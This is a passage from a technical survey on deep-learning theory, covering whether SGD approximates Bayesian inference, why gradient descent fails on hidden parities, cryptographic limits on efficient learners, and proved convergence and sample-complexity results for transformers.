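This bound loosens in proportion to the width W, so it doesn't guarantee learning at infinite width either. It extends to corrupted labels, but if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order Wε. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the bound is informative only when fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

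### Can the noise in SGD do the sampling?

The noisy gradient descent described earlier for mean-field networks is a form of Langevin dynamics. With the right temperature, small steps and enough time, it samples from the posterior. SGD is also noisy, because each batch contains only some of the examples. In 2017 Mandt, Hoffman and Blei used this similarity to analyze SGD with a constant learning rate as approximate Bayesian inference.

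A calculation for one direction near a minimum shows what would have to hold. Suppose the average loss is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. Let c be the variance of the gradient from one example to another, and B the batch size. Then

- SGD settles into a distribution with variance of about ηc/(2Bh);
- the posterior after n examples has variance 1/(nh), if we ignore the prior.

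The two variances agree only if ηc/(2B) equals 1/n. A single learning rate can achieve this in every direction only if c is the same in all of them. But under log loss, c equals h when the model's probabilities are accurate, so SGD has the same variance, η/(2B), in every direction, while the posterior is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

With 10,000 examples, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0064, the posterior and SGD both have a standard deviation of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 1. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the posterior's standard deviation is 1, but SGD's is still 0.01. SGD also needs on the order of 1.6 million steps, or 5,000 passes through the data, to settle in that direction.

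The noise in SGD also changes as the weights move. Under squared loss, it vanishes once the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD does not converge exactly to the posterior, and caution that the analogy may hold only for prohibitively long training runs. The analogy can't explain their results, because most of their runs stopped as soon as a pass through the data produced no training errors. They consider the argument about basins of attraction more relevant, because it doesn't require SGD to reach a stationary distribution.

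### Cold posteriors

Researchers can also sample the posterior of a finite network, without the infinite-width approximation, by running a Langevin-like process for a very long time. Wenzel and colleagues did this in 2020 and found larger differences from SGD than the Gaussian-process comparisons had. Their predictions improved when they sampled from a "cold" posterior, whose density is proportional to the ordinary one raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1. At T = 0.1, every example counts ten times, and the prior is also raised to the tenth power.

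One cause of the benefit from cold posteriors is data augmentation, which means training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The usual likelihood doesn't describe this correctly. Izmailov and colleagues used much more exact sampling in 2021 and found little benefit from cold posteriors without augmentation. Aitchison proposed another cause the same year, which is that the makers of standard data sets tend to keep images whose labels people agree on. The labels are therefore less noisy than the likelihood assumes, and each deserves more weight.

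The cold-posterior effect is consistent with the regret bounds. The bounds limit how much worse the mixture can do than the best weights, and when a bound is millions of bits, another learner could do much better than the mixture without violating it. If gradient descent behaves like a cold posterior on data where the effect occurs, its regret against the ordinary mixture may be negative.

### The objection from local search

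Even if noise and temperature caused no trouble, gradient descent could still reach functions only through a series of small improvements. In the dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob debate how much this matters. Bushnaq had presented a deliberately simplified account in which simple functions take up more of the weight space, so fitting a large network by SGD crudely approximates Solomonoff induction. Hänni objected that some simple ideas are hard to reach by local search, giving the example that wheels are hard to evolve. A commenter on the dialogue calls conditioning a prior on data "a completely different learning algorithm" from gradient descent.

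Vaintrob's more specific objection is that training favors, at each moment, the most efficient improvement on the network's current solution, which need not lead to the most efficient solution overall. Training can only reach an algorithm if a path of learnable steps leads to it from a typical starting point. Parity is the standard example of a function with no such path. Vaintrob expects networks to find solutions made of more separate parts than the posterior would favor. In a possible example from Hänni, networks that learn group operations (a generalization of addition and multiplication) may combine many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance, whose errors largely cancel in the sum.

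Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal. Murfet, in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, also accepts that Bayesian learning is not SGD, but expects the difference to be less profound than it looks. He thinks the posterior probabilities of regions of weight space will govern the statistics of training to a significant degree, but says this has yet to be shown.

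The image experiments support Murfet's expectation for easy tasks, but they hardly test the objection. A Gaussian process with fixed features already classifies more than 98% of the digits correctly, so training doesn't involve finding any difficult intermediate steps. A better test would use a task that exact Bayesian learning solves only by changing the features.

Direct comparisons of this kind appear to be rare for transformers. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) come close in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, which studies a single attention layer with one head. The layer's task is to output the previous token at each position. This is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated pattern by looking up what followed the current token last time. The researchers derive an approximate posterior over attention patterns from the weight prior, assuming a very large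 embedding dimension and a high level of noise.

With few training sequences, the most probable pattern spreads attention evenly over the context. At around 300 sequences, the most probable pattern jumps to one that copies the previous token, and the predicted loss drops suddenly. If the layer uses linear attention instead of the usual softmax, the copying pattern emerges gradually. Training with Adam and Bayesian sampling of the weights both showed the same behavior.

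This is encouraging evidence that a posterior can predict when a transformer component learns a new feature. But it is weak evidence against the local-search objection, because Lavie and colleagues started the sampling runs from Adam's solutions and left out the Adam runs that got stuck in local minima.

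## Parity and other patterns that gradient descent misses

Parity is the clearest test of the local-search objection. We can calculate the Bayesian mixture's exact loss and prove that gradient descent fails, even though another method solves the problem in seconds on an ordinary computer.

### A hidden subset of 1,000 bits

Each input is a list of 1,000 random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows this rule but not the positions.

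There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so a mixture that weights them equally has a regret of at most 1,000 bits. Adding two inputs bit by bit, modulo 2, also adds their labels modulo 2. With three-bit inputs, for example, if 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, their sum 101 must have label 1. When a new input is a sum of earlier ones, all the subsets that fit the earlier examples give it the same label, and the mixture loses nothing. Otherwise, half of those subsets give it label 0 and half give it label 1, so the mixture loses one bit. This can happen at most 1,000 times. With random inputs, only one subset still fits after about 1,002 examples on average, and the mixture makes no further errors.

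A learner that always gives each label a probability of ½ has a loss of one bit per example. After a million examples, its regret relative to the mixture is 999,000 bits and still growing.

A program can compute the mixture's predictions exactly without checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 with 1,000 unknowns, one for whether each position belongs to the subset. Gaussian elimination solves such a system by subtracting equations from one another. Kim and Suzuki (2024) say in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that this takes about d examples and d³ steps for d bits, or a billion simple steps here. To compute the predictions, the program uses the same equations to check whether a new input is a sum of old ones. Gradient descent's difficulty with parity therefore does not come from the mixture being hard to compute.

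### Why the gradient barely depends on the subset

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is wrong about only one of 1,000 positions therefore predicts no better than chance, so a learner that improves its guess in small steps gets no sign of progress.

The effect on the gradient follows from a short calculation. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let h(x) be the parity, p(x) the network's output and g(x) the derivative of that output with respect to one weight. With the loss ½(p − h)², the expected gradient for this weight is

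average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

Only the second term depends on the subset, and it is the correlation between g and the parity. The 2ᵈ parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g². For a random subset, the expected squared correlation is thus at most that average divided by 2ᵈ. Summing over the weights gives a theorem of Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. At any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across subsets is at most

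G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is the average squared length of the vector of derivatives. The architecture matters only through G. Even if G is a million, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset has a typical length below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵ for 1,000 bits. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors in the rest of the gradient hide it completely.

This is an example of the statistical-query argument. A statistical-query learner chooses a quantity and receives its average over the whole data distribution, with a small error. It has no access to individual examples. If the quantity lies between −1 and 1 and the error can be up to 0.001, the same sum of squares shows that the correct answer for random labels is within the allowed error for all but at most a million subsets. Each query therefore rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰¹ candidates, so the learner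 may need around 10²⁹⁵ queries.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) studies gradient descent with a little random noise added to the weights at each step. It proves that, for sufficiently large d, no polynomial-size network trained this way learns parities of d bits noticeably better than chance in fewer than 2^(d/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. The noise can have a variance as small as 2^(−d/10). Gradient descent fails because it averages over examples. If noise that small were in the labels instead, one could round it away and find the parity by Gaussian elimination.

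The difficulty also appears in practice at much smaller sizes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, more than enough to represent any parity of d bits. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

The same paper describes a result similar to the one for parity for high-frequency waves in an unknown direction, with inputs from a smooth distribution. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the argument to any class of functions whose values at different inputs are almost pairwise independent, unless someone carefully tunes the input distribution. With parity, for example, if each input had exactly one bit on, its label would directly reveal whether that bit's position belongs to the subset.

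### The effect on regret

Predictions unrelated to random labels lose at least one bit per example on average. When gradient descent fails in this way, its regret relative to the mixture over subsets is therefore at least about n − 1,000 bits after n examples.

The same problem arises with any prior that gives parities reasonable weight. A typical subset has about 500 positions, and a circuit for its parity needs about 2,000 AND, OR and NOT gates. Describing this circuit takes about 50,000 bits under the circuit prior, so after a million examples, gradient descent's regret relative to this prior is still at least 950,000 bits.

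Exact Bayesian learning over weights does much better than gradient descent on parity. A hidden layer of about 1,500 ReLU neurons, with about 1.5 million weights, can represent any parity of 1,000 bits. With 16 bits per weight and a uniform prior over all settings, the mixture's regret is at most 24 million bits. Over a billion examples, that is at most 0.024 bits per example, while gradient descent loses a whole bit per example. The circuit-prior theorem gives a guarantee that still holds as the network gets wider. In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Vaintrob mentions a construction by Hänni that computes the parity with only two layers. Gradient descent therefore behaves very differently from a sample from the posterior here, although the two agreed well on handwritten digits.

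The size of the subset makes a large difference. There are about 166 million subsets of three positions out of 1,000. The mixture loses at most 28 bits on a subset of this size, and a typical correlation is on the order of 1/13,000, which is small but measurable. Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent with full gradients and polynomial resources can learn random parities of k bits only if k stays constant as the number of inputs grows.

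Feature learning can reduce the number of examples needed, though not necessarily the number of training steps. Suzuki and colleagues proved in 2023 that noisy mean-field training learns parities of k bits from a number of examples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent that does not depend on k. However, their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with d.

### Training on one example at a time

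The impossibility results assume that each gradient averages over very many examples. A finite sample contains accidental correlations that the full distribution lacks. Over 10,000 random inputs, two parities typically have a correlation of about 0.01 instead of exactly zero. Kim and Suzuki prove a lower bound for finite training sets that gets stronger with more examples.

The limit disappears when SGD uses one example per step. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can then match the accuracy of any polynomial-time learning algorithm if it starts from a suitable network. They build a network of polynomial size in which some weights serve as memory, and the updates from single examples carry out the algorithm's steps. For example, SGD on such a network can learn the parity of a hidden subset of 1,000 bits by running an algorithm that solves linear equations. The starting weights don't depend on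 the hidden subset, and the construction tolerates small errors in the weights.

This shows that no theorem can rule out SGD learning parity without restricting the network, the noise or the batch size. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the designer put the learning algorithm into the starting weights. Such a network has low regret relative to a prior over parities for the same reason a Gaussian elimination program does.

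Random starting weights have the same distribution at every input position, so if noisy gradient descent fails on a randomly chosen subset, it also fails on a typical fixed one. Abbe and Sandon conjecture more broadly that, even without added noise, both gradient descent and SGD fail to learn a function in a polynomial number of steps if its average squared correlation with randomly initialized networks falls faster than any polynomial.

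### Learning parity in stages

Parity becomes easy to learn when the training data include intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki arrange the k positions of the subset as the leaves of a binary tree. Each higher node is the parity of the two nodes below it, and the top node is the label. A one-layer transformer must produce the nodes in order, as a chain of thought, and the loss counts errors at every node.

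Kim and Suzuki first use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier nodes while it learns to predict the next one. The model only has to find the right pair among the earlier bits. For the right pair, the product of the two bits and the node's value is always +1. For any other pair, the average of this product is close to zero, with random deviations of order 1/√n. The right pair therefore stands out in the gradient, and one large step can learn the whole tree if n grows slightly faster than d². Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spread up the tree. Kim and Suzuki prevent this by setting later outputs to zero until the model has learned the level below, and the model then learns the tree in log₂ k steps.

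In experiments with 64 input bits and 100,000 examples, a model trained only on the final label for parities of 32 bits never did better than guessing, and adding layers did not help. Training on the intermediate nodes reduced the loss on those nodes, but the model solved the problem only when either teacher forcing or the check on earlier levels was added.

In Vaintrob's version, which he calls xor "with advice", the network must output all the parities in the tree at once. For four bits, the outputs are the parities of the first two, the last two and all four. Kernel methods still provably need exponential time or exponentially many examples, but according to Vaintrob, ordinary training works. In a collaborator's experiments, a network learning 16-bit parity first formed the parities of 4 and 8 bits in its early layers and then combined them.

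The intermediate answers help the Bayesian mixture too. With 1,000 inputs and a subset of 512 positions, there are 511 nodes, and choosing the right pair for each takes about 20 bits. A mixture over pairs loses about 10,000 bits, most of it within the first 20 or so examples. Kim and Suzuki's theorem requires on the order of a million examples or more. Stages let gradient descent learn the function in a feasible time, but they don't guarantee low regret along the way.

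They also change the data, since the intermediate answers reveal the subset piece by piece. Whether real data contain such help is an empirical question. For example, a textbook that works through a long multiplication gives the intermediate results, but a table of final products does not.

A trained model may also get around the obstacle. In the dialogue with Lucius Bushnaq, Vaintrob notes that a network that understands language and logic could solve parity in polynomial time. It could read examples from its context and apply Gaussian elimination, which it might have learned from text about algebra.

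### The limit for every efficient learner

Gaussian elimination works only because the labels contain no errors. It needs about 1,000 correct equations, and if a random tenth of the labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. If the mixture allows for the errors, its regret against a forecaster who knows the subset is still at most 1,000 bits. Abbe and Sandon note that learning parities from noisy labels can be hard for any algorithm, not just gradient descent.

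Cryptography gives a more general limit. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If one exists, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function F(key, x), which is quick to compute with the key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) use this to show that no efficient learner for general circuits exists if one-way functions do, because such a learner could tell F's outputs from coin flips. The argument also works for log loss.

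1. Choose a random key of 256 bits and use F to label random inputs with one bit each.
2. A Bayesian mixture over keys loses at most 256 bits on all the labels together.
3. Suppose that some efficient learner loses noticeably less than one bit per label on average.
4. Run this learner on labels that come either from F or from coin flips. On coin flips, no learner's expected loss is below one bit per label. A lower total loss would therefore reveal that the labels came from F, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

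Every efficient learner's regret relative to the mixture over keys thus grows by almost one bit per example. Replacing that mixture with a time-bounded Solomonoff prior, which covers only programs that finish within a polynomial time limit, adds only the length of a program for F to the loss. The circuit prior adds more, up to about a million bits if F with its key takes 30,000 gates, but this amount doesn't grow with the number of examples, while an efficient learner's loss does. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner has low regret relative to either prior on all data. This result is asymptotic, meaning that as the key gets longer, the learner's time and data may grow only polynomially with its length. A learner with enough time to try every key would have low regret.

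The same argument applies to computing the exact Bayesian mixture over a network's weights. Small networks can compute F, so the mixture would learn F with bounded regret. A fast general method for computing the mixture would therefore break the cryptography too, so we can't expect to compute its predictions efficiently in general.

### Universal extrapolation

The corresponding problem for sequences is called universal extrapolation. An unknown efficient program that uses random bits has printed the beginning of a string, and the task is to continue the string with approximately the right probabilities. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that this is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

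*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the task as a form of inversion, in which we are given a program's output and must sample random bits that could have produced it. If we can do this for a program that treats part of its random input as another program and runs it, we can also predict. We sample an input that produces the string so far, keep running the program it encodes, and read off the continuation. This amounts to sampling from the predictions of a time-bounded Solomonoff mixture.

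*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when a certain compression problem is mildly hard on average. The problem is to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit.

Drawing from such a prior is easy, since we only have to run random programs. The hard part is conditioning on the past. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, show how much can be done with unconditional samples. In their setting, an unknown program of K bits generates the inputs within a known time limit, and a fixed function from a known class labels them. The class has VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. They count wrong predictions instead of bits. Leaving out constants, an exponential-time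 algorithm has a regret of

d log T + dK

after T rounds, while their faster algorithm replaces K by 2^(K + 2 log K). For K = 20 and d = 3, the second term rises from 60 to about 1.3 billion. The running time of the faster algorithm also grows like Tᵈ, which rules out parities of 1,000 bits, because their VC dimension is 1,000.

### Priors that efficient learners can follow

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. That can't hold for the outputs of pseudorandom functions, but it could hold for data with structure that is easier to find.

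Goldberg and colleagues describe a theorem by Hirahara and Nanashima that makes the distinction precise without any cryptographic assumption. Divide a sequence into blocks whose length grows like the logarithm of the sequence's length. For each block, find the shortest description from which a fast program can print it, if the program can also read all the earlier blocks. If the expected sum of these lengths is close to the entropy of the source, apart from a small overhead per block, then an efficient learner can predict most symbols to any fixed accuracy. The converse also holds. (The theorem measures description length by the probability that a random program prints the block.)

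Suppose the labels in each block take up 20 bits. If a pseudorandom function generates them, a program could compute a block's labels from the 256-bit key, but the program for every block would have to include the key, and a program that lists the 20 bits directly is shorter. The whole sequence has a short description even though its individual blocks do not. If the labels come from a noiseless parity, a short program can recover the subset from the earlier examples by Gaussian elimination, so describing later labels takes almost no extra bits.

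The proof also gives a learning algorithm, which runs random programs that can read the finished blocks and keeps those that reproduce the current block so far. Because the block is short, a random program succeeds often enough for the search to take polynomial time. But for a permitted error of ε, that time is n^(O(1/ε)), which could mean n¹⁰ or more for an error of 0.1. Goldberg and colleagues point out that next-token prediction has this block-by-block form, but they add that the theory does not yet give guarantees for actual language models.

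For gradient descent from ordinary starting weights, the prior has to be narrower still, because noiseless parity passes the block test but gradient descent fails to learn it. A suitable prior would give more weight to functions made of parts that the network can learn one after another, where each part measurably affects the gradient once the earlier parts are learned. It would also have to depend on the data, because gradient descent learns a 1,000-bit parity easily only when the data include intermediate answers. The circuit prior depends only on the number of gates, so it gives the parity the same weight with or without those answers.

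## What is proved about training transformers

A "convergence rate" for transformers can mean the number of gradient steps until the network fits its training data, the number of examples a learner needs before it predicts new ones well, or how fast the average excess loss relative to a Bayesian mixture, R(n)/n, approaches zero.

If the labels are coin flips, a large network can memorize ten thousand of them, but no number of examples will help it predict the next one. The Bayesian mixture can't predict it either, so the network's regret is close to zero if it gives each outcome a probability of 50%, and large if it guesses confidently. The mixture can learn the hidden parity of 1,000 bits from few examples, but gradient descent on large batches needs too many steps to be feasible.

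Most theorems about transformers concern rates in the number of training steps or examples. The third rate also requires a prior, and even the infinite-width limit of the weight prior is more complicated for attention layers than for the shallow networks discussed earlier.

### Random attention layers at infinite width

An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying the token vector at one by a query matrix and the vector at the other by a key matrix, then taking the inner product of the results. For each position, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies every token vector by a value matrix and outputs the weighted average of the results.

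If the vectors have dimension n and the weights are random, the inner product has a typical size of √n, so practical transformers divide it by √n. Theorists have also tried dividing by n, because the limit is then a Gaussian process for any number of heads. But *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) points out that all the scores then shrink to zero as n grows, so every token gets the same weight and the attention layer only computes a plain average. Using the same matrix for queries and keys avoids this but makes the layer less flexible.

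With the standard √n scaling, a single head's output does not become Gaussian at any width, because its coordinates all use the same random attention weights and so stay dependent on one another. Hron and colleagues prove that the output converges to a Gaussian process if the number of heads also goes to infinity, because the randomness in the individual heads' weights then averages out. The kernel has no closed form with softmax, so they replaced softmax with the identity function in their experiments with this scaling.

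Real transformers have between one head and a few hundred. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, derive the limit for a fixed number of heads and the standard scaling. The scores converge to jointly Gaussian variables that are independent of the value vectors. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian with a variance that depends on them. For example, if one head averages four tokens whose values are uncorrelated with variance 1, the output has variance 1/4 when the softmax weights are equal and 1 when one token gets all the weight. Because the scores are random, the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. In simulations with vectors of dimension 256, the predicted distribution closely matched the actual one for 1 head and for 256 heads.

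Sakai and colleagues study only random weights, but their result implies that a Bayesian learner with few heads can learn which tokens to attend to, even at infinite width. With infinitely many heads, the kernel is fixed before the data arrive. With a few heads, the prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each possible set of attention scores, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities as data come in. This fits the earlier finding that a single attention head can switch abruptly to copying the previous token. The theorem covers one layer, and its extension to several layers is open.

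### Which functions the infinite-head prior favors

Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, work out which functions a single transformer block is biased toward in the Gaussian-process limit. The block predicts the next token from L context tokens and one final token. Its weights are the same at every position, and the vectors that mark the positions are drawn independently at random from one distribution, so shuffling the L context tokens leaves the kernel unchanged.

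If the data distribution also stays the same under shuffling, this symmetry limits what the network can learn quickly.

1. The kernel splits the possible target functions into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. After N examples with noise variance σ², the learner has recovered a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/N) of a component, so it needs about σ²/λ examples to learn half of it.
2. Shuffling the tokens turns some components into others, and components that mix in this way must have the same eigenvalue.
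3. All the eigenvalues together add up to about 1. A component from a family of M mixing components therefore has an eigenvalue of at most about 1/M, and learning it takes at least about σ²M examples.

Functions that ignore the order of the context can belong to families of size 1. Functions that depend on the token at a particular position belong to a family of size L − 1, and functions that depend on particular pairs of positions belong to a family whose size grows like L²/2. For a context of L = 1,000 tokens, the sizes are 1, 999 and 498,500.

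These sizes also enter the regret bound for Gaussian processes. The squared kernel norm of a target of typical size 1 is at least the size of its family. With yes-or-no labels, it then takes at least 25,000 examples for the bound B√(cn) to guarantee an average excess loss of 0.1 nats if the target depends on a single position, and at least 12 million if it depends on pairs of positions. Lavie and colleagues note that an induction head computes a function of the second kind, because it combines two context tokens.

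The prior suits some tasks well. For a mixture of simple random sources with two symbols, the target depends only on symmetric counts. A network with softmax attention can learn this target from a number of examples that does not grow with L, while a fully connected network needs a number proportional to L. Language is a harder case because word order matters. Pairwise token correlations in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, were approximately symmetric under shuffling, but such correlations capture little of what a language model has to learn.

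### Steps needed to fit the data

Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, prove that gradient descent can drive the training loss of a shallow transformer to zero. Their network has one softmax attention layer, a ReLU layer, an average over positions and a linear output, and it trains on squared loss. If γ is the step size, the loss after t steps is at most

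(1 − γα²/2)ᵗ · initial loss,

where α is the smallest singular value of the matrix that holds the last hidden layer's outputs for all N training examples. When α is positive, those outputs are linearly independent. Some change to the output weights then always reduces the error, so the gradient can't vanish before the loss does. Most of the proof consists of showing that α starts out large enough and that training does not destroy it.

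With the standard scaling of the scores, the theorem requires a width of order N³ for N training examples, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples that is about 10¹², whereas GPT-3, with 96 heads of dimension 128, has a width of 12,288. So large a width is probably far from necessary, since networks of width 100 converged in an experiment with 100 examples. The labels in that experiment were random numbers, which illustrates that fitting the training data this way does not imply that a network can predict new data.

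Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, need much less width because they restrict the target. Their network has m attention heads, each followed by a single neuron, and m is also its width. After τ steps on n examples with d-dimensional tokens, the training loss of the averaged weights is at most of order

D²/√τ + √(D log n / m) + √(D³/m),

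where D is d plus a term logarithmic in m. The first term comes from stopping after finitely many steps, the second from representing the target with finitely many heads, and the third from approximating the network by a linear function of its weights. Going from 10,000 examples to a trillion roughly triples the width that the second term requires. Under the cubic requirement, the width would grow by a factor of 10²⁴.

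However, the guaranteed error falls more slowly than in Wu and colleagues' theorem, where the loss halves after each fixed number of steps. Here, halving the first term takes four times as many steps.

The bound of Arda and colleagues also does not depend on sequence length. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its token vectors, so the output's norm is at most the largest token norm. The derivative of the output with respect to the scores involves the tokens' weighted covariance, which the largest token norm also bounds. In comparable bounds for recurrent networks, the required width and number of training steps can grow exponentially with sequence length, because the derivative contains a product with one factor per token.

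These advantages depend on the target having a bounded norm under the network's tangent kernel, and on the algorithm moving the weights back into a small neighborhood of their starting values whenever a step takes them outside it. The network therefore learns with nearly fixed features. A target that needs new features may have an enormous norm, as a function of one unknown direction did for shallow networks, and the constants hidden in the bound grow with that norm.

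*Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (2024) proves that gradient descent converges for shallow softmax transformers that are large enough and start from suitable weights, but it also gives cases in which training ends at a suboptimal local solution. Replacing softmax with a Gaussian kernel helps in those cases.

### Learning where to look

For one kind of task, theorists can follow gradient descent while it learns an attention pattern. In sparse token selection, the correct output is the average of K tokens at fixed positions in a sequence of D tokens, and the network has to discover the positions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, prove that the excess squared error of a one-layer transformer after T steps with learning rate η lies between two constant multiples of

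KD⁴/(ηT).

Because the upper and lower bounds match, the rate 1/T can't be improved in this setting. A simplified calculation shows where it comes from. Let g be the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens. The irrelevant tokens then have weights of order e^(−g), and the squared error is of order e^(−2g). The gradient with respect to g is also of order e^(−2g), so each step increases g by an amount proportional to e^(−2g). Therefore e^(2g) grows in proportion to the number of steps T, and the error falls like 1/T. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so g has to grow without bound for the error to approach zero.

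Doubling the sequence length D multiplies the number of steps by 16 at the same learning rate. The theorem also requires the learning rate to shrink like D^(−5/2), which raises the factor to about 90. Part of this dependence arises because the loss sums the errors at all D output positions. The network of Arda and colleagues has a single output and never has to form a sharp attention pattern far from its starting point.

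Zhang and colleagues analyze gradient descent on the exact expected loss, so each step averages over infinitely many examples. The theorem therefore gives no regret bound, although its 1/T error resembles the 1/n excess loss of a Bayesian mixture over a model with finitely many parameters. The network also computes its attention scores from positions alone and learns from Gaussian tokens.

All these results concern one attention layer and squared loss. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two papers on training softmax attention in several layers, both about recovering a graph of dependencies between discrete tokens. Other theorems, about training a transformer to solve regression problems in its context, belong to the context reading of the regret question.

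### Examples needed to predict well

Theorems about examples usually assume that someone has already found the weights that fit the data best. Havrilla and Liao, in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, do so for inputs that lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions inside a space of many more. If nearby inputs have similar target values (the function is Lipschitz), the expected squared error after n examples is at most of order

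n^(−2/(2+d)),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimensions. They cite estimates of d of about 20 for the CIFAR-100 images and 40 for ImageNet. Halving the error bound then takes 2,048 times as much data for d = 20, and about two million times as much for d = 40. If the exponent used the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image instead, the factor would be 2¹⁵³⁷.

The proof builds a transformer that divides the surface into patches and approximates the function on each one. The number of heads has to grow as a power of n. The paper reports similar exponents in the loss curves of small language models. However, the theorem covers only real-valued functions without noise, and nothing guarantees that gradient descent finds the best-fitting weights.

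Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, study functions of T bits that are sums of ω parities over k bits each. They first construct a small transformer that computes such a function and show that its loss rises slowly when the weights change a little. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the error of solutions in such flat regions, for much the same reason that a large volume of good weights lowers a Bayesian mixture's regret. If each weight receives random noise of variance s², the bound on the expected loss after m examples has two main parts:

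- a sharpness term of order s²ωk³, plus a correction for larger perturbations;
- a norm term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks like 1/(s√m).

More noise increases the first and reduces the second. High-degree parities are hard because the network's output has to change completely when an average of bits changes slightly, which makes the network sensitive to its weights.

For ten parities of two bits in a 20-bit input, the bound is informative at 8,192 examples if the correction is measured rather than proved. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, but there are only about a million different 20-bit inputs, so a lookup table would do better. The bound also assumes that the learner fits the data perfectly, with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than the constructed transformer's. Trained networks met these conditions by a wide margin in the experiments,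 but no theorem shows that gradient descent will find such a network.

*Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees*, by Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues, avoids this assumption by proving a bound that holds for all transformers of a given size at once, and therefore for whichever weights training selects. With high probability, after N observations, a transformer's average loss on the data differs from its expected loss at a future time by at most order 1/√N, up to logarithms. The bound covers realistic transformers, with several layers, softmax attention and layer normalization, and the observations can come from a single run of a random process.

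That process has to forget its starting point exponentially fast, though, whereas a book's topic can affect its text from the first page to the last. The theorem also does not show that the training loss will be low. Its explicit constants depend on high-order derivatives of the whole network, which tend to grow factorially with their order.

### Comparison with other architectures

The number of examples needed can also depend strongly on the architecture. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) considers prompts of N tokens in which each position lists q other positions. The correct output at each position is a function of the q listed tokens. With q = 2, one position might list tokens 17 and 402 and another tokens 3 and 95, and the lists change from prompt to prompt.

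| Architecture | Examples needed, different lists at each position | Examples needed, same list at every position |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer with at least q heads | Almost independent of N | Almost independent of N |
| Recurrent network | At least of order Nᶜ for some c > 0 | Almost independent of N |
| Feedforward network | At least of order N times the token dimension | At least of order N times the token dimension |

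A transformer can use a separate head to look up each of the q listed tokens. With fewer than q heads, it can't learn the general task, however much data it has. A recurrent network has to keep in its internal state everything that might be needed at a later position, and a feedforward network has to learn separate weights for each position where a relevant token could be.

The lower bound for feedforward networks also holds at points where the gradient of a regularized loss is zero, so it applies to gradient descent if training reaches such a point. The upper bound for transformers again assumes that the network has the best-fitting weights, and also that it receives position vectors that already encode the lists. In experiments with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, the architectures ranked in the same order.

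### The error of an optimal Bayesian learner

In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) ask how well any learner could do if a random network produced the data. As in the teacher-student setting, their learner's prior is the distribution that the network is drawn from. The network can be a deep feedforward network that labels inputs, or a transformer that generates a sequence token by token.

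The framework rests on a link between error and information. Let θ be the random network's weights and ν_θ(x) the probability that this network gives to the data x. The mixture's regret against the true network, averaged over networks and data, is

average of log( ν_θ(x) / ξ(x) ) = I(θ; x),

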